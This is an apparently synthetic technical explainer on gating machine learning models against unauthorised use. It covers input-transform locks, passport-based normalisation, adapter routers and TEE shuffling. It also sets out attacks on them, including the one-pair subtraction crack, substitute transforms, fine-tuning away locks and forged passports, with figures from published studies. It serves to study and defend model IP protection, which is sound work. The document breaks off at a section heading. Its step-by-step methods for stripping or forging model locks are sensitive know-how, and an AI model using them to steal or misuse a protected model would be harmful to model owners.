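# Protecting separately trained authorisation modules against extraction, forgery and cracking

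## How a gated model works and where it can be attacked

An authorisation module, or gate, is a component that either decides whether a request to a machine learning model gets the model's full performance or makes that performance possible. Some gates check a token, while others alter the input in a way the model needs in order to work. The model behind the gate is called a locked model because it performs badly or lacks some ability without the module or the right key. A credential is whatever an authorised user presents, such as a token, a key or a specially altered image. Owners use gates when an expensive or sensitive model has to run on computers they do not control.

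Most owners avoid that situation by keeping the model on their own servers. The customer sends a request, the server checks the account and runs the model, and only the answer is sent back. A password is enough there because the customer never holds the model. The drawbacks, as Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) describe in *OML*, are that customers hand over private data and the owner can filter their inputs or swap the model without asking. The usual alternative is to publish the model for anyone to download, but then the owner can't charge for it or enforce any rule about its use. The owner can't reverse that decision either. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote the International AI Safety Report's point that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once it is public.

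A gate is meant to offer something in between. A hospital could run a diagnostic model on its own machines, with its own patients' data, but the copy would work only for requests that the model's owner had approved. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes another use, in which anyone may download the model but only people who hold a key can use one sensitive ability, such as advanced virology.

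Moving the model to the customer's machine changes what an attacker can do. A cloud service can limit the number of requests per account, but Pei, Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *LymphNode* that a local device answers as many as the attacker sends. The user may also be able to read and change the model itself, which is called white-box access. Someone with black-box access can only send queries and see the answers. Giving customers a key does not restore the control that a server provides. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) observe in *TransLinkGuard* that once the owner has distributed a key that unlocks the whole model, anyone can copy the model and the key together.

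Gates serve a different purpose from watermarks, which help an owner prove a theft afterwards. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes watermarking as passive verification and gating as active authorisation control.

### Some machine learning terms

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes the results (called activations or features) to the next layer. The weights are numbers set by training, and there are often billions of them. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when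 it is 0.01.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data. It costs far less than training from scratch, so it is equally useful to a model's owner and to someone who has stolen the model.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper still. As Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, set it out, the original weight matrix W of a layer stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. For an input x the layer then computes

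h = Wx + BAx.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter holds 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. The adapter is a small separate file that an operator can attach or detach, which makes it a natural component for a lock.

### Four places for a gate

The gate can be placed in front of the model, where it alters the inputs. Chen and Wu (2018), in *Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy*, drew on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They trained a classifier to perform well on slightly altered images and badly on raw ones, and gave authorised users a transform module that makes the alteration. *IDEA* (2024) describes a later version in which the alteration hides a secret key in the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one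 locked classifier got 93.15% of the keyed images right and 10.13% of the raw ones, which is about what guessing would achieve. The same network without a lock got 93.58% of raw images right, so authorised users lose almost no accuracy.

A gate inside the model acts on the activations passed between its layers or on the layers themselves. In *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026), the owner keeps a secret matrix and makes a new key for each request by mixing its rows in random proportions. The owner then adds the key to the activations or multiplies them by a function of the key. Yan also trained the classifier to choose an extra "reject" output when the key is wrong. Pei and colleagues' plug-in disturbs the features by default and cancels the disturbance only if it finds a valid credential in the first layer's output. El Feghali and colleagues use a list of swaps as the key. Applying it exchanges parts of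 the network between layers, affecting about 5% of the weights, and turns the same downloaded file into a more capable model.

A gate placed beside the model works as a switch between adapters. Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave the base language model unchanged and train several adapters on an organisation's private text. One adapter reveals names and addresses, and the others mask or blur them. A small router checks for a key token at the start of the prompt and picks the adapter. *SecureGate* (2026) describes a similar router that can fall back on its cautious adapter when confidence is low. The weak point is the revealing adapter, because it is a file that anyone with a copy can use without a token. Shaaban and Elmahallawy therefore assume that an attacker sees only the service's responses, never the adapters. Under that assumption, their gate does the same job as a password on a server, with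 finer control over what each user sees.

The last place is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of secure hardware that the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Running a whole language model there would be roughly fifty times slower, according to a figure Li and colleagues cite. They therefore shuffle the rows of the model's weight matrices, leave the shuffled model on the ordinary processor, and put only a small module in the TEE to reorder the features to match. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) compares other designs that corrupt a few chosen weights and keep those weights' positions and true values in the TEE.

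### The check that an attacker can delete

None of this ingenuity would be necessary if the obvious design worked. In the obvious design the user sends the owner a short digest of the input x, and the owner returns a token p, which is a digital signature on that digest. Only someone with the owner's private key can make such a signature, but anyone can check it. The model M comes in a wrapper with one rule:

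*if the token p verifies for input x, return M(x); otherwise return nothing.*

Even an unforgeable signature would not protect the model against an attacker with white-box access. Cheng and colleagues, who use this wrapper as their example of a naive approach, note that the attacker can find the conditional statement, remove it, and call M directly. This works because the signature proves only that the owner approved the input, while M's weights and arithmetic are the same with or without the check.

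That attack is removal, in which the attacker cuts out or bypasses the gate while keeping the model's performance. The attacker can get the same effect without editing the file by tampering with the program's memory while it runs so that the check comes out true.

The signature does stop forgery, in which an attacker produces a token for a new input that the wrapper accepts although the owner never issued it. Cracking recovers the secret itself, here the owner's private key, perhaps through a bug or a side channel such as the timing of the computation. The attacker can then forge tokens for every input.

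In a replication attack, the attacker collects examples of the gate's behaviour and trains a substitute to imitate it. Here the examples would be inputs paired with their tokens, and the attack would fail because a good signature scheme leaves no pattern to learn. But replication is a serious threat to a gate like Chen and Wu's, because their transform module is at most a small neural network, and another small network may well learn to imitate it.

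Extraction, the broadest of the terms, means obtaining a working copy of the module, or of the protected model without its lock. An attacker can do this by replication or by deleting the wrapper's check. They can also do it without breaking anything, by buying genuine tokens, recording the answers, and training a surrogate, a model of their own that matches M. Papers use the terms differently, so two schemes that both claim to resist extraction may have faced quite different attacks. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) limits "model extraction" to surrogates trained on query answers and treats copying the file as theft. *Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "cracking" for any attack on the authorisation module, including rebuilding it.

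Cheng and colleagues conclude that the check must be integrated with the computation that produces good answers, so that deleting the check ruins that computation. How well a gate achieves this depends a good deal on the attacker's access and resources.

### What the attacker holds

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts attacks by whether information leaks through queries, data, side channels or gradients. For gated models, it is more useful to sort them by what the attacker already has. Chen and Wu distinguished three cases in 2018 (a copied model, raw inputs, and pairs of raw and processed inputs), and later work has added others. The cases can't be ranked from least to most access, because an eavesdropper may have pairs but no model, while a thief may have the model but no pairs.

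**An attacker with only the stolen model** runs it unmodified, hoping it works without a key. Yan tried this with a locked classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned 99.2% of the images to the reject class and classified 0.9% correctly. This is a weak test, because the deletable wrapper would pass it too.

An attacker who has raw inputs (ordinary images of the right kind) but no example of a credential can try to forge one by guessing the alteration that the model needs, or by training a generator and keeping whatever outputs the locked model responds to. In *IDEA*'s experiments, an attacker with 5,000 raw images performed at chance on CIFAR-10, and the best result on any of four datasets was 22.13%.

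**Input–output pairs.** An attacker with pair access has inputs from both before and after the module has processed them. If the module adds the same pattern to every image, a single pair is enough, because subtracting one image from the other reveals the pattern. If the pattern varies with the image, the attacker has to replicate the module. In *IDEA*, attackers reached only 16.06% accuracy with 3,000 pairs from CIFAR-10, and 56.84% with 5,000. *IDEA* counts that as resistance, since a genuine credential gives about 93%. But accuracy was still rising steeply when the experiment stopped, so we can't safely infer how an attacker with 10,000 pairs would do. Collecting so many pairs is difficult for an eavesdropper, as *IDEA* says, but a dishonest licensee who runs the transform module locally can make them at will.

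**Unlimited queries.** An attacker who can query the model without limit can use its answers to train a surrogate. Authorised queries are much more useful for this, because a locked model returns near-useless answers to unauthorised ones. The attacker can also learn more from each authorised query by choosing inputs on which the surrogate is least certain. Unlimited queries also permit guessing. Pei and colleagues put the chance that a random input matches their 32-bit credential at about one in 4.3 billion. At a thousand queries a second, an attacker would expect a match in about fifty days, but would gain only one accepted input, not the key.

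An attacker with the **full weights** can remove the lock or fine-tune it away. Yan replaced the output layer of the same digit classifier with one that had no reject class, then trained the resulting network on 50 labelled images. This restored accuracy to 97.9%, compared with 64.8% for a network trained from scratch on the same images, and used no knowledge of the secret matrix. Language models that check the prompt for a password are also vulnerable. El Feghali and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small number of demonstrations recovered the locked abilities. The classifiers in *IDEA* were more resistant, staying well below normal accuracy even after fine-tuning on a fifth of the original training data. However, handwritten digits are easy to classify, so comparing this result with Yan's does not show which scheme is stronger.

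**A public base model.** Many owners start from a model that anyone can download and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so an attacker who has both the public original and the scrambled product can try to work out the scrambling by matching the two. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports a cracking attack of this kind on a scheme that keeps its secrets in a TEE. Across six combinations of model and task, the attack recovered 99.92% to 100% of the hidden permutation without querying the locked model or using any of the owner's fine-tuning data. An owner can ration tokens and watch for eavesdroppers, but cannot withdraw a base model that is already public.

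## A gate that alters the input, and attackers who copy it

In December 2018 Chen and Wu, at the University of Maryland, presented the input-altering gate mentioned above. Later schemes have overtaken it, but it is still useful for understanding how replication works, because the design is simple and its inventors attacked it themselves. The fullest account is their patent application, *Anti-piracy Framework For Deep Neural Networks* (Wu and Chen, 2020).

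Wu and Chen split an image classification system into a small transform module, G, and a much larger classifier, F, that runs on ordinary hardware. G turns a raw image x_r into a processed image x_p = G(x_r), which the user passes to F. The owner has to guard only G, and F contains no conditional statement for a thief to delete. Encrypting all the classifier's weights could also protect it, but running it would then take either secure hardware large enough for the whole network or arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and Wu and Chen thought both would need too many resources.

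### Training the transform and the classifier

Training lowers a loss with three terms:

E = αE_p + βE_r + γ‖x_p − x_r‖

E_p is the usual cross-entropy on the processed image, so lowering it makes F accurate for authorised users. E_r is the probability that F assigns to the right class for the raw image, so lowering it makes F fail for everyone else. The last term is the size of the alteration. Wu and Chen set α and β to 1 and γ to 0.01.

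If F gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on the processed image and 0.02 on the raw one, and the alteration has size 1.8, the loss is 0.105 + 0.02 + 0.018, or about 0.14. If F gave the right class 0.9 on both images, the loss would be about 1.02, so training pushes F away from classifying raw images correctly.

The middle term makes the classifier perform worse on unauthorised inputs. In *Security Enhancement and Bias Mitigation for Emerging Sensing and Learning Systems*, a doctoral dissertation that develops the scheme further, Chen (2021) trained some classifiers on altered images without that term, and they worked about as well on unauthorised inputs as on authorised ones.

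Lowering the probability of the right class left the locked classifiers correct on only about 1% of raw images, well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. To avoid the right answer that reliably, F must still be able to recognise it, so its wrong answers carry information that an attacker might use. Wu and Chen mention an alternative term that pushes F towards equal probabilities for all classes. Chen later took that approach, and accuracy on raw images rose towards chance.

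The size term keeps the processed images close to ordinary ones, so a network designed for ordinary images still suits them and people can view and store them as usual. The size of the alteration is a trade-off between separating authorised from unauthorised inputs and keeping accuracy high for authorised users. In Chen's later tests on small colour photographs, classifiers could hardly separate the two kinds of input when the alteration was very small. When it was ten times the normal size, authorised users lost more than ten points of accuracy.

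Chen and Wu built three versions of G. In the fixed version, the owner draws one random pattern before training and adds it to every image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each pixel has a 20% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 20% chance of losing 0.1, and otherwise stays the same. Training then adjusts only F, and the size term has no effect because the pattern never changes.

The learned version also adds one pattern to every image, but the pattern is learned during training. Each training step passes images through G and then F and computes the loss. It then calculates how a small change in each weight of F and each number in the pattern would affect the loss, and adjusts them all together. F comes to depend on the pattern, and the pattern becomes easier for F to detect.

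The generator version uses the same procedure, but G is a small neural network that produces a different pattern for each image. Its first layer applies 16 filters to each five-by-five patch of a greyscale image, and its second combines their outputs into one value per pixel. The two layers have a little over 400 adjustable numbers in total.

The lock only slightly reduced accuracy for authorised users. Wu and Chen tested ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on two datasets, and the learned and generator versions stayed within 0.2 points of an unlocked classifier on both. The fixed version lost about one point, probably because a random pattern is rarely the best one. AprilPyone and Kiya (2021) found a larger loss when they rebuilt the scheme for CIFAR-10 in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*. Their version correctly classified 92.89% of processed images and 14.21% of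 raw ones, compared with 95.45% for an unlocked network.

### One pair or many

The subtraction attack described earlier cracks the fixed and learned versions with one pair. Take four pixels from one image, before and after processing:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processed | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Raw | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Difference | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

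The bottom row is the secret. If the same pixels in another image have the values 0.30, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.60, the attacker adds the bottom row and gets 0.40, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.70, the same values the real module would produce. The attacker does this without training anything or looking inside F.

An attacker who targets the generator has to train a substitute on many pairs instead. Wu and Chen tested this attack on the assumption that the attacker knew the structure of G but not its weights.

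They also tested an attacker who has raw images but no pairs. This attacker knows how the owner draws patterns for the fixed version, draws new ones in the same way, and adds them to the raw images. The researchers repeated each attack several times on ResNet-20 classifiers for the Fashion dataset, which has 60,000 small training pictures of clothing in ten classes. The table gives the average percentage of test images that F classified correctly, with the attacker's best result in brackets.

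| | Fixed | Learned | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised use | 91.65 | 92.56 | 92.55 |
| Stolen F, raw images | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| Guessed patterns | 66.23 (78.96) | 55.37 (79.42) | 3.17 (4.95) |
| Substitute, 10% of pairs | one pair suffices | one pair suffices | 75.05 (82.11) |
| Substitute, 50% of pairs | – | – | 76.31 (84.17) |
| Substitute, all pairs | – | – | 77.24 (86.00) |

The results for guessed patterns reveal a more serious weakness in the fixed version than the one-pair crack does. A guessed pattern is unrelated to the secret one, so on the pixels that the secret pattern changes, it is as likely to shift them in the wrong direction as the right one. Yet guessed patterns restored accuracy to 66% on average. F had evidently learned to tell speckled images from clean ones, so almost any speckle worked. The loss did not penalise accurate predictions on images with the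 wrong pattern, because E_r covers only raw images. Keeping the pattern secret therefore protects very little, since an attacker can forge a working credential without cracking the pattern.

The generator version did not have this weakness. Guessed patterns raised accuracy to at most 4.95%, but an attacker with 6,000 pairs could build a substitute that reached 82.11%.

### What the remaining gap is worth

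Wu and Chen interpret these results as evidence of resistance. They argue that the attacker's shortfall of more than five percentage points is substantial, because researchers often consider a one-point improvement in a classifier significant.

A researcher compares a new classifier with the best existing one, but the relevant comparison for a thief is with whatever they could get without stealing. The lock cut accuracy by 91 points, from 92.55% to 1.55%. The best substitute recovered 84.45 of those points, or about 93%. With a tenth of the pairs, the best substitute recovered about 89% of them.

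The best substitute still left F wrong on 14% of images, nearly twice the authorised user's 7.45%, and that difference could matter a great deal in a medical product. An attacker would also need some labelled images to find out which of several substitutes is best. On average, substitutes trained on all the pairs recovered about 83% of the withheld accuracy. The attacker with all 60,000 pairs is also slightly unrealistic, because someone who has every training image and can get the labels could train their own classifier.

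But the remaining gap probably doesn't reflect a real barrier. The substitute had the same structure as G, so some setting of its roughly 400 parameters would have copied G exactly. Ten times as many pairs improved the best result by only four points, which suggests that the attacker's training method limited the substitute more than a shortage of examples did. A better method might close the gap, and nothing in the design rules one out.

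### Attacks on the classifier itself

In all these tests the attacker has stolen F but only runs it on one altered image after another. An attacker with white-box access can also fine-tune F or use its weights to search for an alteration that works, but Wu and Chen did not test either attack.

The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from locks that scramble an image with a secret key, for instance by shuffling the pixels within each small block. AprilPyone and Kiya took three CIFAR-10 classifiers with such locks and fine-tuned them on 1,000 labelled images, 2% of the training set. The classifiers reached 75% to 81% accuracy, compared with 94% to 95% with the right key.

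In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) ran a harder version of the test, in which the attacker retrains the classifier to accept a key the attacker made. Accuracy reached 41% to 55% with 1,000 images and 83% to 87% with 10,000, compared with 90% to 93% with the right key. They too took the shortfall as a sign of robustness. It is unclear how much the stolen weights contributed, because a new network trained on the same 10,000 images might also have done quite well.

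Chen and Wu's classifier should be easier to repair than these. Its training images looked almost like ordinary ones, and Chen's experiment without the locking term suggests that what a network learns from such images carries over to raw ones. This is a guess until someone tests it. Fine-tuning does not break every lock, as the earlier results from *IDEA* showed. That scheme ties the locked and unlocked behaviour together inside the network, and an attacker who tried to remove the lock by deleting filters got less than 20% accuracy.

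The second untried attack has since worked against a similar gate. In *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small pattern derived from the user's hardware unlocks the classifier when it appears on the image. The attacker starts with an arbitrary pattern and a mask that determines where it goes. At each step the attacker applies the pattern to labelled ordinary images, measures the stolen classifier's error, and adjusts the pattern and mask to reduce it. This requires no pairs. On CIFAR-10 the resulting pattern restored a ResNet-18 classifier to 94.26% accuracy, slightly above the 94.13% that an authorised user gets. (Elsewhere the paper gives 91.84% for what seems to be the same experiment, which would still be a near-complete break.) The attack did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, where it brought the same type of network to 14.10%, compared with 53.03% for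 an authorised user.

A single pattern for all images might not unlock Chen and Wu's generator version, since guessed patterns did so badly, but an attacker could train a small network instead. The owner trained G by backpropagating the loss through F, and an attacker who has F and some labelled images can do the same with F's weights fixed. The substitute would not have to resemble G, as long as F works with it.

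Yang and colleagues defended their gate by adding heavy random noise to the training images, so that the classifier no longer responded to small, clean patterns. The attacker's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 14.18%, but authorised accuracy also fell, to 78.48%, which few owners would accept. They also report that fine-tuning failed against their original design, but they tried it with only 100 images. In AprilPyone and Kiya's tests of scrambled inputs, fine-tuning with 100 images recovered only 17% to 44% accuracy, while 1,000 images recovered 75% or more.

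### Sealing the transform in a camera

Wu and Chen propose building G into a camera to make pairs hard to get. The camera's internal electronics process each photograph before it leaves the device and never export the raw version. A user can take a processed photograph with this camera or a raw one with another, but cannot obtain both versions of the same photograph.

The arrangement has a second use. If F identifies people from their faces, it will work only on pictures from authorised cameras, so someone who obtains F can't simply run it on photographs from the internet. But legitimate users can't run it on their existing pictures either.

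A sealed camera would not protect the fixed and learned versions. Every photograph it takes contains the same pattern, and averaging many photographs blurs the scenes together while leaving the pattern intact. If a pixel's brightness typically varies by 0.25 between scenes, averaging 400 photographs reduces that variation by a factor of 20, to about 0.0125, while the pattern still adds or subtracts 0.1. The attacker can then read the pattern from the average.

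The generator version has no constant pattern for the attacker to average. The attacker could collect approximate pairs by photographing a scene with two cameras, or by pointing the authorised camera at a known picture on a screen. It is unclear whether this would work, because differences in alignment and lighting might well obscure such a small alteration. The camera therefore probably makes replication from pairs harder for this version.

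It doesn't stop the attacks on F, because fine-tuning and searching need the classifier and some labelled images, and the camera protects neither. Pei and colleagues address this for their own gate by assuming a trusted runtime that hides the model's memory and gradients (the information used to adjust each number to lower the loss). That blocks both attacks as long as the assumption holds. But the owner then has to guard the whole model, which Chen and Wu split their system to avoid.

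### Replaceable keys

Wu and Chen also suggested controlling the alteration with a key, a number 32 to 256 bits long. An owner could revoke one key and issue another without fully retraining the classifier, and a single classifier could serve many cameras. They reported no experiments with keys at that stage.

Chen built a keyed version three years later. The key seeds a random number generator, which fills a small four-layer network with weights of −1, 0 or 1. That network turns each image into a pattern that either changes the brightness of the pixels or shifts them slightly. Training adjusts only F. The new loss rewards F for correct answers when the key is right and pushes it towards useless answers on raw images, images processed with a random wrong key, and images from an imitation of G that Chen had trained on pairs. Including the wrong-key images repairs the flaw that let almost any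 speckle unlock the earlier, unkeyed version.

The results varied considerably with the network and the type of alteration. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer network with brightness patterns gave authorised users 92.02% accuracy, while the best substitute trained on pairs reached only 60.82%, an improvement on 2018. With a smaller network and shifted pixels, however, the best substitute reached 77.20%, compared with 79.41% for authorised users, so the lock barely hindered an attacker who had pairs.

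Even the better result may overstate the protection, because F was trained to reject an imitation produced by the same procedure that Chen then used to attack it. F was not trained to reject a substitute that an attacker builds differently or trains through F.

Chen tried 10,000 random keys, and none did as well as the right one. At 95% confidence, this shows only that good keys are rarer than about three in 10,000. It does not support Chen's conclusion that they make up fewer than one in 100 million. Even if one key in 10,000 were good, 10,000 random guesses would miss every good key about 37% of the time. Some wrong keys were also useful to an attacker, since the best of them brought the 56-layer network to 59.05%.

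Random guessing is also a poor way to look for a key. MaungMaung and Kiya attacked their own scrambling locks by starting from a random key, swapping two of its elements at a time, and keeping each swap that improved accuracy. One lock had 2^48 (about 281 trillion) possible keys, but a single pass through the 1,128 possible swaps found one that gave 80.97% accuracy, compared with 92.29% for the correct key. The method did much worse on the other locks. It would not work directly on Chen's key, because two similar keys produce unrelated weights, but an attacker could search for the weights instead.

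The keyed version also lacks the replaceable key that Wu and Chen had hoped for. Its loss function trains F to fail for every key except one, so changing the key requires retraining F. Even after retraining, a thief who has the old classifier and a working substitute for G can keep using them together.

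## Forging credentials and passports

Chen and Wu's gate alters the image before it reaches the classifier. Later designs check for a credential inside the network. Passport schemes calculate some of the network's settings from a secret array of numbers, so the wrong array gives the wrong settings. LymphNode, the plug-in by Pei and colleagues, checks the first layer's output for a 32-bit key. In their inventors' tests, random guesses failed against both, but this is little evidence that either would resist an attacker who has the model's weights or some genuine credentials to learn from.

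### Settings calculated from a passport

Passports began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. Owners were already hiding watermarks in the weights for this purpose, but Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, showed that a thief can find a different watermark that also passes the owner's test, without changing the weights. Against one scheme, the search took 50 seconds and needed no training data, and the 256-bit counterfeit passed the test with a perfect score. They call this an ambiguity attack because two people can then produce equally good evidence that they own the same model.

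Fan and colleagues concluded that the weakness arises because a watermarked model works just as well whether or not anyone presents the watermark. They therefore made the model's accuracy depend on the passport.

In an image network, each layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces one channel of output. A normalisation layer then rescales each channel:

output = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

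Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. The scale γ and the shift β are normally just two numbers set by training. Fan and colleagues calculate them from a passport, a pair of arrays P_γ and P_β with the same shape as the layer's input:

γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ),  β = Avg(W ∗ P_β)

W is the layer's filter, ∗ means sliding it over the array, and Avg averages the result. The owner fixes the passport first. Training then adjusts W until it both processes images well and turns the passport into a useful scale and shift.

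Suppose a filter covers one pixel at a time in two input channels, with weights 0.5 and −0.3. If the passport's average values in those channels are 0.8 and 0.2, the scale is 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34. A wrong passport with averages of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.05 − 0.27 = −0.22, which reverses the output channel's sign. When this happens in hundreds of channels, the later layers receive meaningless input.

The owner can also write a message in the signs of the scale factors. An extra term in the training loss,

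Σ max(0.1 − γ_i b_i, 0),

penalises any scale factor γ_i that lacks the chosen sign b_i (+1 or −1) or lies too close to zero. Eight signs encode one letter, so a layer with 256 channels can hold 32 characters.

A passport can prevent unauthorised use only if users have to supply it whenever they run the model, which adds about 10% to the running time. Fan and colleagues also offer versions in which users get ordinary scale and shift values and the owner keeps the passport as evidence, but these don't stop a thief from using the model.

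### Evidence that only the right passport works

Fan and colleagues write that an attacker's success "depends on the odds of correctly guessing the secret passports". In their tests, random passports gave about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing the class at random. They also offer a proof that nobody can reverse-engineer a second passport that passes verification. But the proof assumes that every forged passport lowers accuracy, which is the point in dispute, so the claim depends on the experiments.

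In their strongest experiment, Fan and colleagues gave an attacker the whole training set and let them adjust the scale and shift values while the other weights stayed fixed. The forgeries reached at most 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an early image network, and 70% with ResNet-18, compared with about 91% and 95% for the owner. After seeing these results, Fan and colleagues chose to count a passport as genuine if its accuracy was no more than 3 percentage points below the owner's for AlexNet, or 20 for ResNet-18. The forgeries missed these thresholds by only about four or five points, so a slightly better attack would have passed.

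### A second passport that works

*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents a much better attack. The attacker has the stolen weights and some labelled images but no passport. They can easily find the passport layers because those are the ones with no scale and shift values.

They first checked that other solutions exist. They initialised the 64 scale factors of one passport layer with different combinations of signs and retrained the network on the full training set. Accuracy stayed close to the original 94.70%, although about 40% of the final signs differed from the owner's.

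Many passports also produce exactly the same scale under the formula for γ. In the example above, averages of 0.74 and 0.10 give 0.37 − 0.03 = 0.34, the same as the genuine passport. In the last filter layer of Fan and colleagues' AlexNet, P_γ contains 16,384 numbers but determines only 256 scale factors, so a forger has a lot of freedom in choosing them.

The thief is also missing less than the passport's size suggests. That AlexNet has 1,152 channels in total, so even if every layer uses a passport, the thief lacks only 2,304 scale and shift values. A few thousand labelled images may be enough to estimate them.

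The difficulty is that scale factors rarely change sign during training, which Fan and colleagues had counted as a strength. Chen and colleagues got round it by feeding the scale factors through a small two-layer network and training that as well:

γ″ = γ + W₂ · f(W₁ · γ + b₁) + b₂

Here γ is the list of a layer's scale factors, f is a simple non-linear function, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the weights of the small new network. Changing one of these weights can move many scale factors together, which helps them cross zero. The attacker starts with every scale at 1 and every shift at 0, then lowers the classification error by adjusting only the scales, the shifts and that network. The result is a fixed list of numbers that fits into an ordinary normalisation layer.

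The table compares this attack's accuracy with that of adjusting the scale and shift values directly. Caltech-256 is a harder collection of photographs in 256 categories.

| Network and dataset | Share of training data | Genuine passport | Direct adjustment | With the small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 90.20 | 83.62 | 88.16 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 90.20 | 64.82 | 84.22 |
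| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10% | 75.05 | 70.73 | 73.26 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2% | 75.05 | 53.91 | 70.12 |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 10% | 55.43 | 24.93 | 47.85 |

The attacker doesn't need the owner's images. In another test, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave the attacker the other 10,000. The forged passport reached 92.17% accuracy, compared with 93.12% for the genuine one, and about 92% of its signs differed from the owner's. With 2,000 images, the forgery reached 85.67%. The attack was weaker on Caltech-256, where it lost more than seven points.

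Fan and colleagues' attack reached only 70% accuracy on ResNet-18 with the entire training set. Chen and colleagues exceeded 92% on the same kind of network with a tenth of the data, even when all 18 layers they targeted used passports. The earlier experiment measured the limits of one training method, and the same is probably true of Chen and Wu's tests of substitute transforms.

### Why the proof of ownership failed

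In court, the owner would argue that the model works with their passport and fails with any other, so they must have trained it. Chen and colleagues' attack undermines this argument because a thief can present a different passport that works almost as well, and the court can't tell from accuracy alone which came first. Evidence of ownership has to be hard for a non-owner to produce, but this forgery requires only the stolen weights and a modest set of labelled images.

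Even if a court asked for more, such as a signature that spells out a readable name, the original scheme would still have been open to forgery. *Steganographic Passport* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack with forged signatures that differed from the owner's in about half their bits. Against Fan and colleagues' scheme and one of its successors, the forger's signature matched the model perfectly in all eight combinations of network and dataset.

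The attack is even more damaging when the passport is used as a gate. The thief can put the new scale and shift values straight into the model and run it without a passport, which amounts to removing the gate.

### Tying the signature to the passport

Liu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification*, tried to repair the proof of ownership with a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits that changes completely if the file changes at all. Nobody has a practical way to construct a file that gives a chosen string. The owner hashes the passport and trains the signs of the scale factors to match the hash. A forger then needs a passport that gives good accuracy and whose hash matches those signs, but each adjustment that improves the accuracy completely changes the hash.

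Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, tested this against a forger who has the genuine passport and 30% of the training data but leaves the model unchanged. On AlexNet and CIFAR-10, the forged passport gave 89.94% accuracy, compared with 91.37% for the genuine one, and produced every sign correctly. Its hash matched only 50.65% of the signs, about the rate expected by chance, so the forger would lose the ownership dispute. But a court calculates the hash and the network doesn't, so the hash doesn't stop a thief who only wants to use the model.

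A forger who can change the weights can also choose a passport, hash it, and retrain part of the network until the signs match. Cui and colleagues tested this attack with 10% of the training data. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a forged passport for Liu and colleagues' scheme matched every sign and gave 94.24% accuracy. A forged passport for Cui and colleagues' own design, which also uses a hash, reached 92.87%. On AlexNet, the same attack reached only 53.16% and 16.11%, respectively.

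The low figures may overstate the protection. Cui and colleagues used a version of the attack that adjusts each scale factor separately, which Chen and colleagues had found weaker. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers, that version reached 83.92%, while the version that adjusts the factors together reached 92.11%. The outcome also depended on the non-linear function after each passport layer. A forged passport for Cui and colleagues' ResNet-18 gave 17.76% with one function and 91.93% with another. The hash was the same both times, so the difference probably reflects how easily the attacker could train the network.

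Cui and colleagues also require the owner to disclose the evidence before releasing the model, and they require the version users run to agree with the version used for verification to within 0.05 percentage points. The ResNet-18 forgery left a gap of 1.83 points, so it would fail the 0.05-point limit. Early, dated disclosure may well be more useful, since it gives a court a reason to prefer one working passport over another.

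Xu and colleagues returned to using passports as gates. They found that a network can still work with the wrong passport because its layers smooth away small differences. In one test, a passport issued for one customer's copy of the model gave 92.51% accuracy on another's. They then added a shrunken copy of the passport directly to the scale and shift values, which reduced accuracy with mismatched passports to less than 21%.

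They tested this design with random passports, which averaged 10.15% accuracy on AlexNet, and with a forger who had the genuine passport and wanted a different one. That forger reached 82.36%, about nine points below normal. Neither test covers a thief who has the model and several thousand labelled images but no passport. Such a thief could fit the scale and shift values directly, as Chen and colleagues did. The new connection would probably not hinder this, because the attack never uses a passport.

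Xu and colleagues' hash check works as an access control when the owner runs it on a server, although there it does no more than a password would. Of 400 requests, it accepted all 100 with genuine credentials and rejected all 300 with forged ones.

### A key hidden in the first layer

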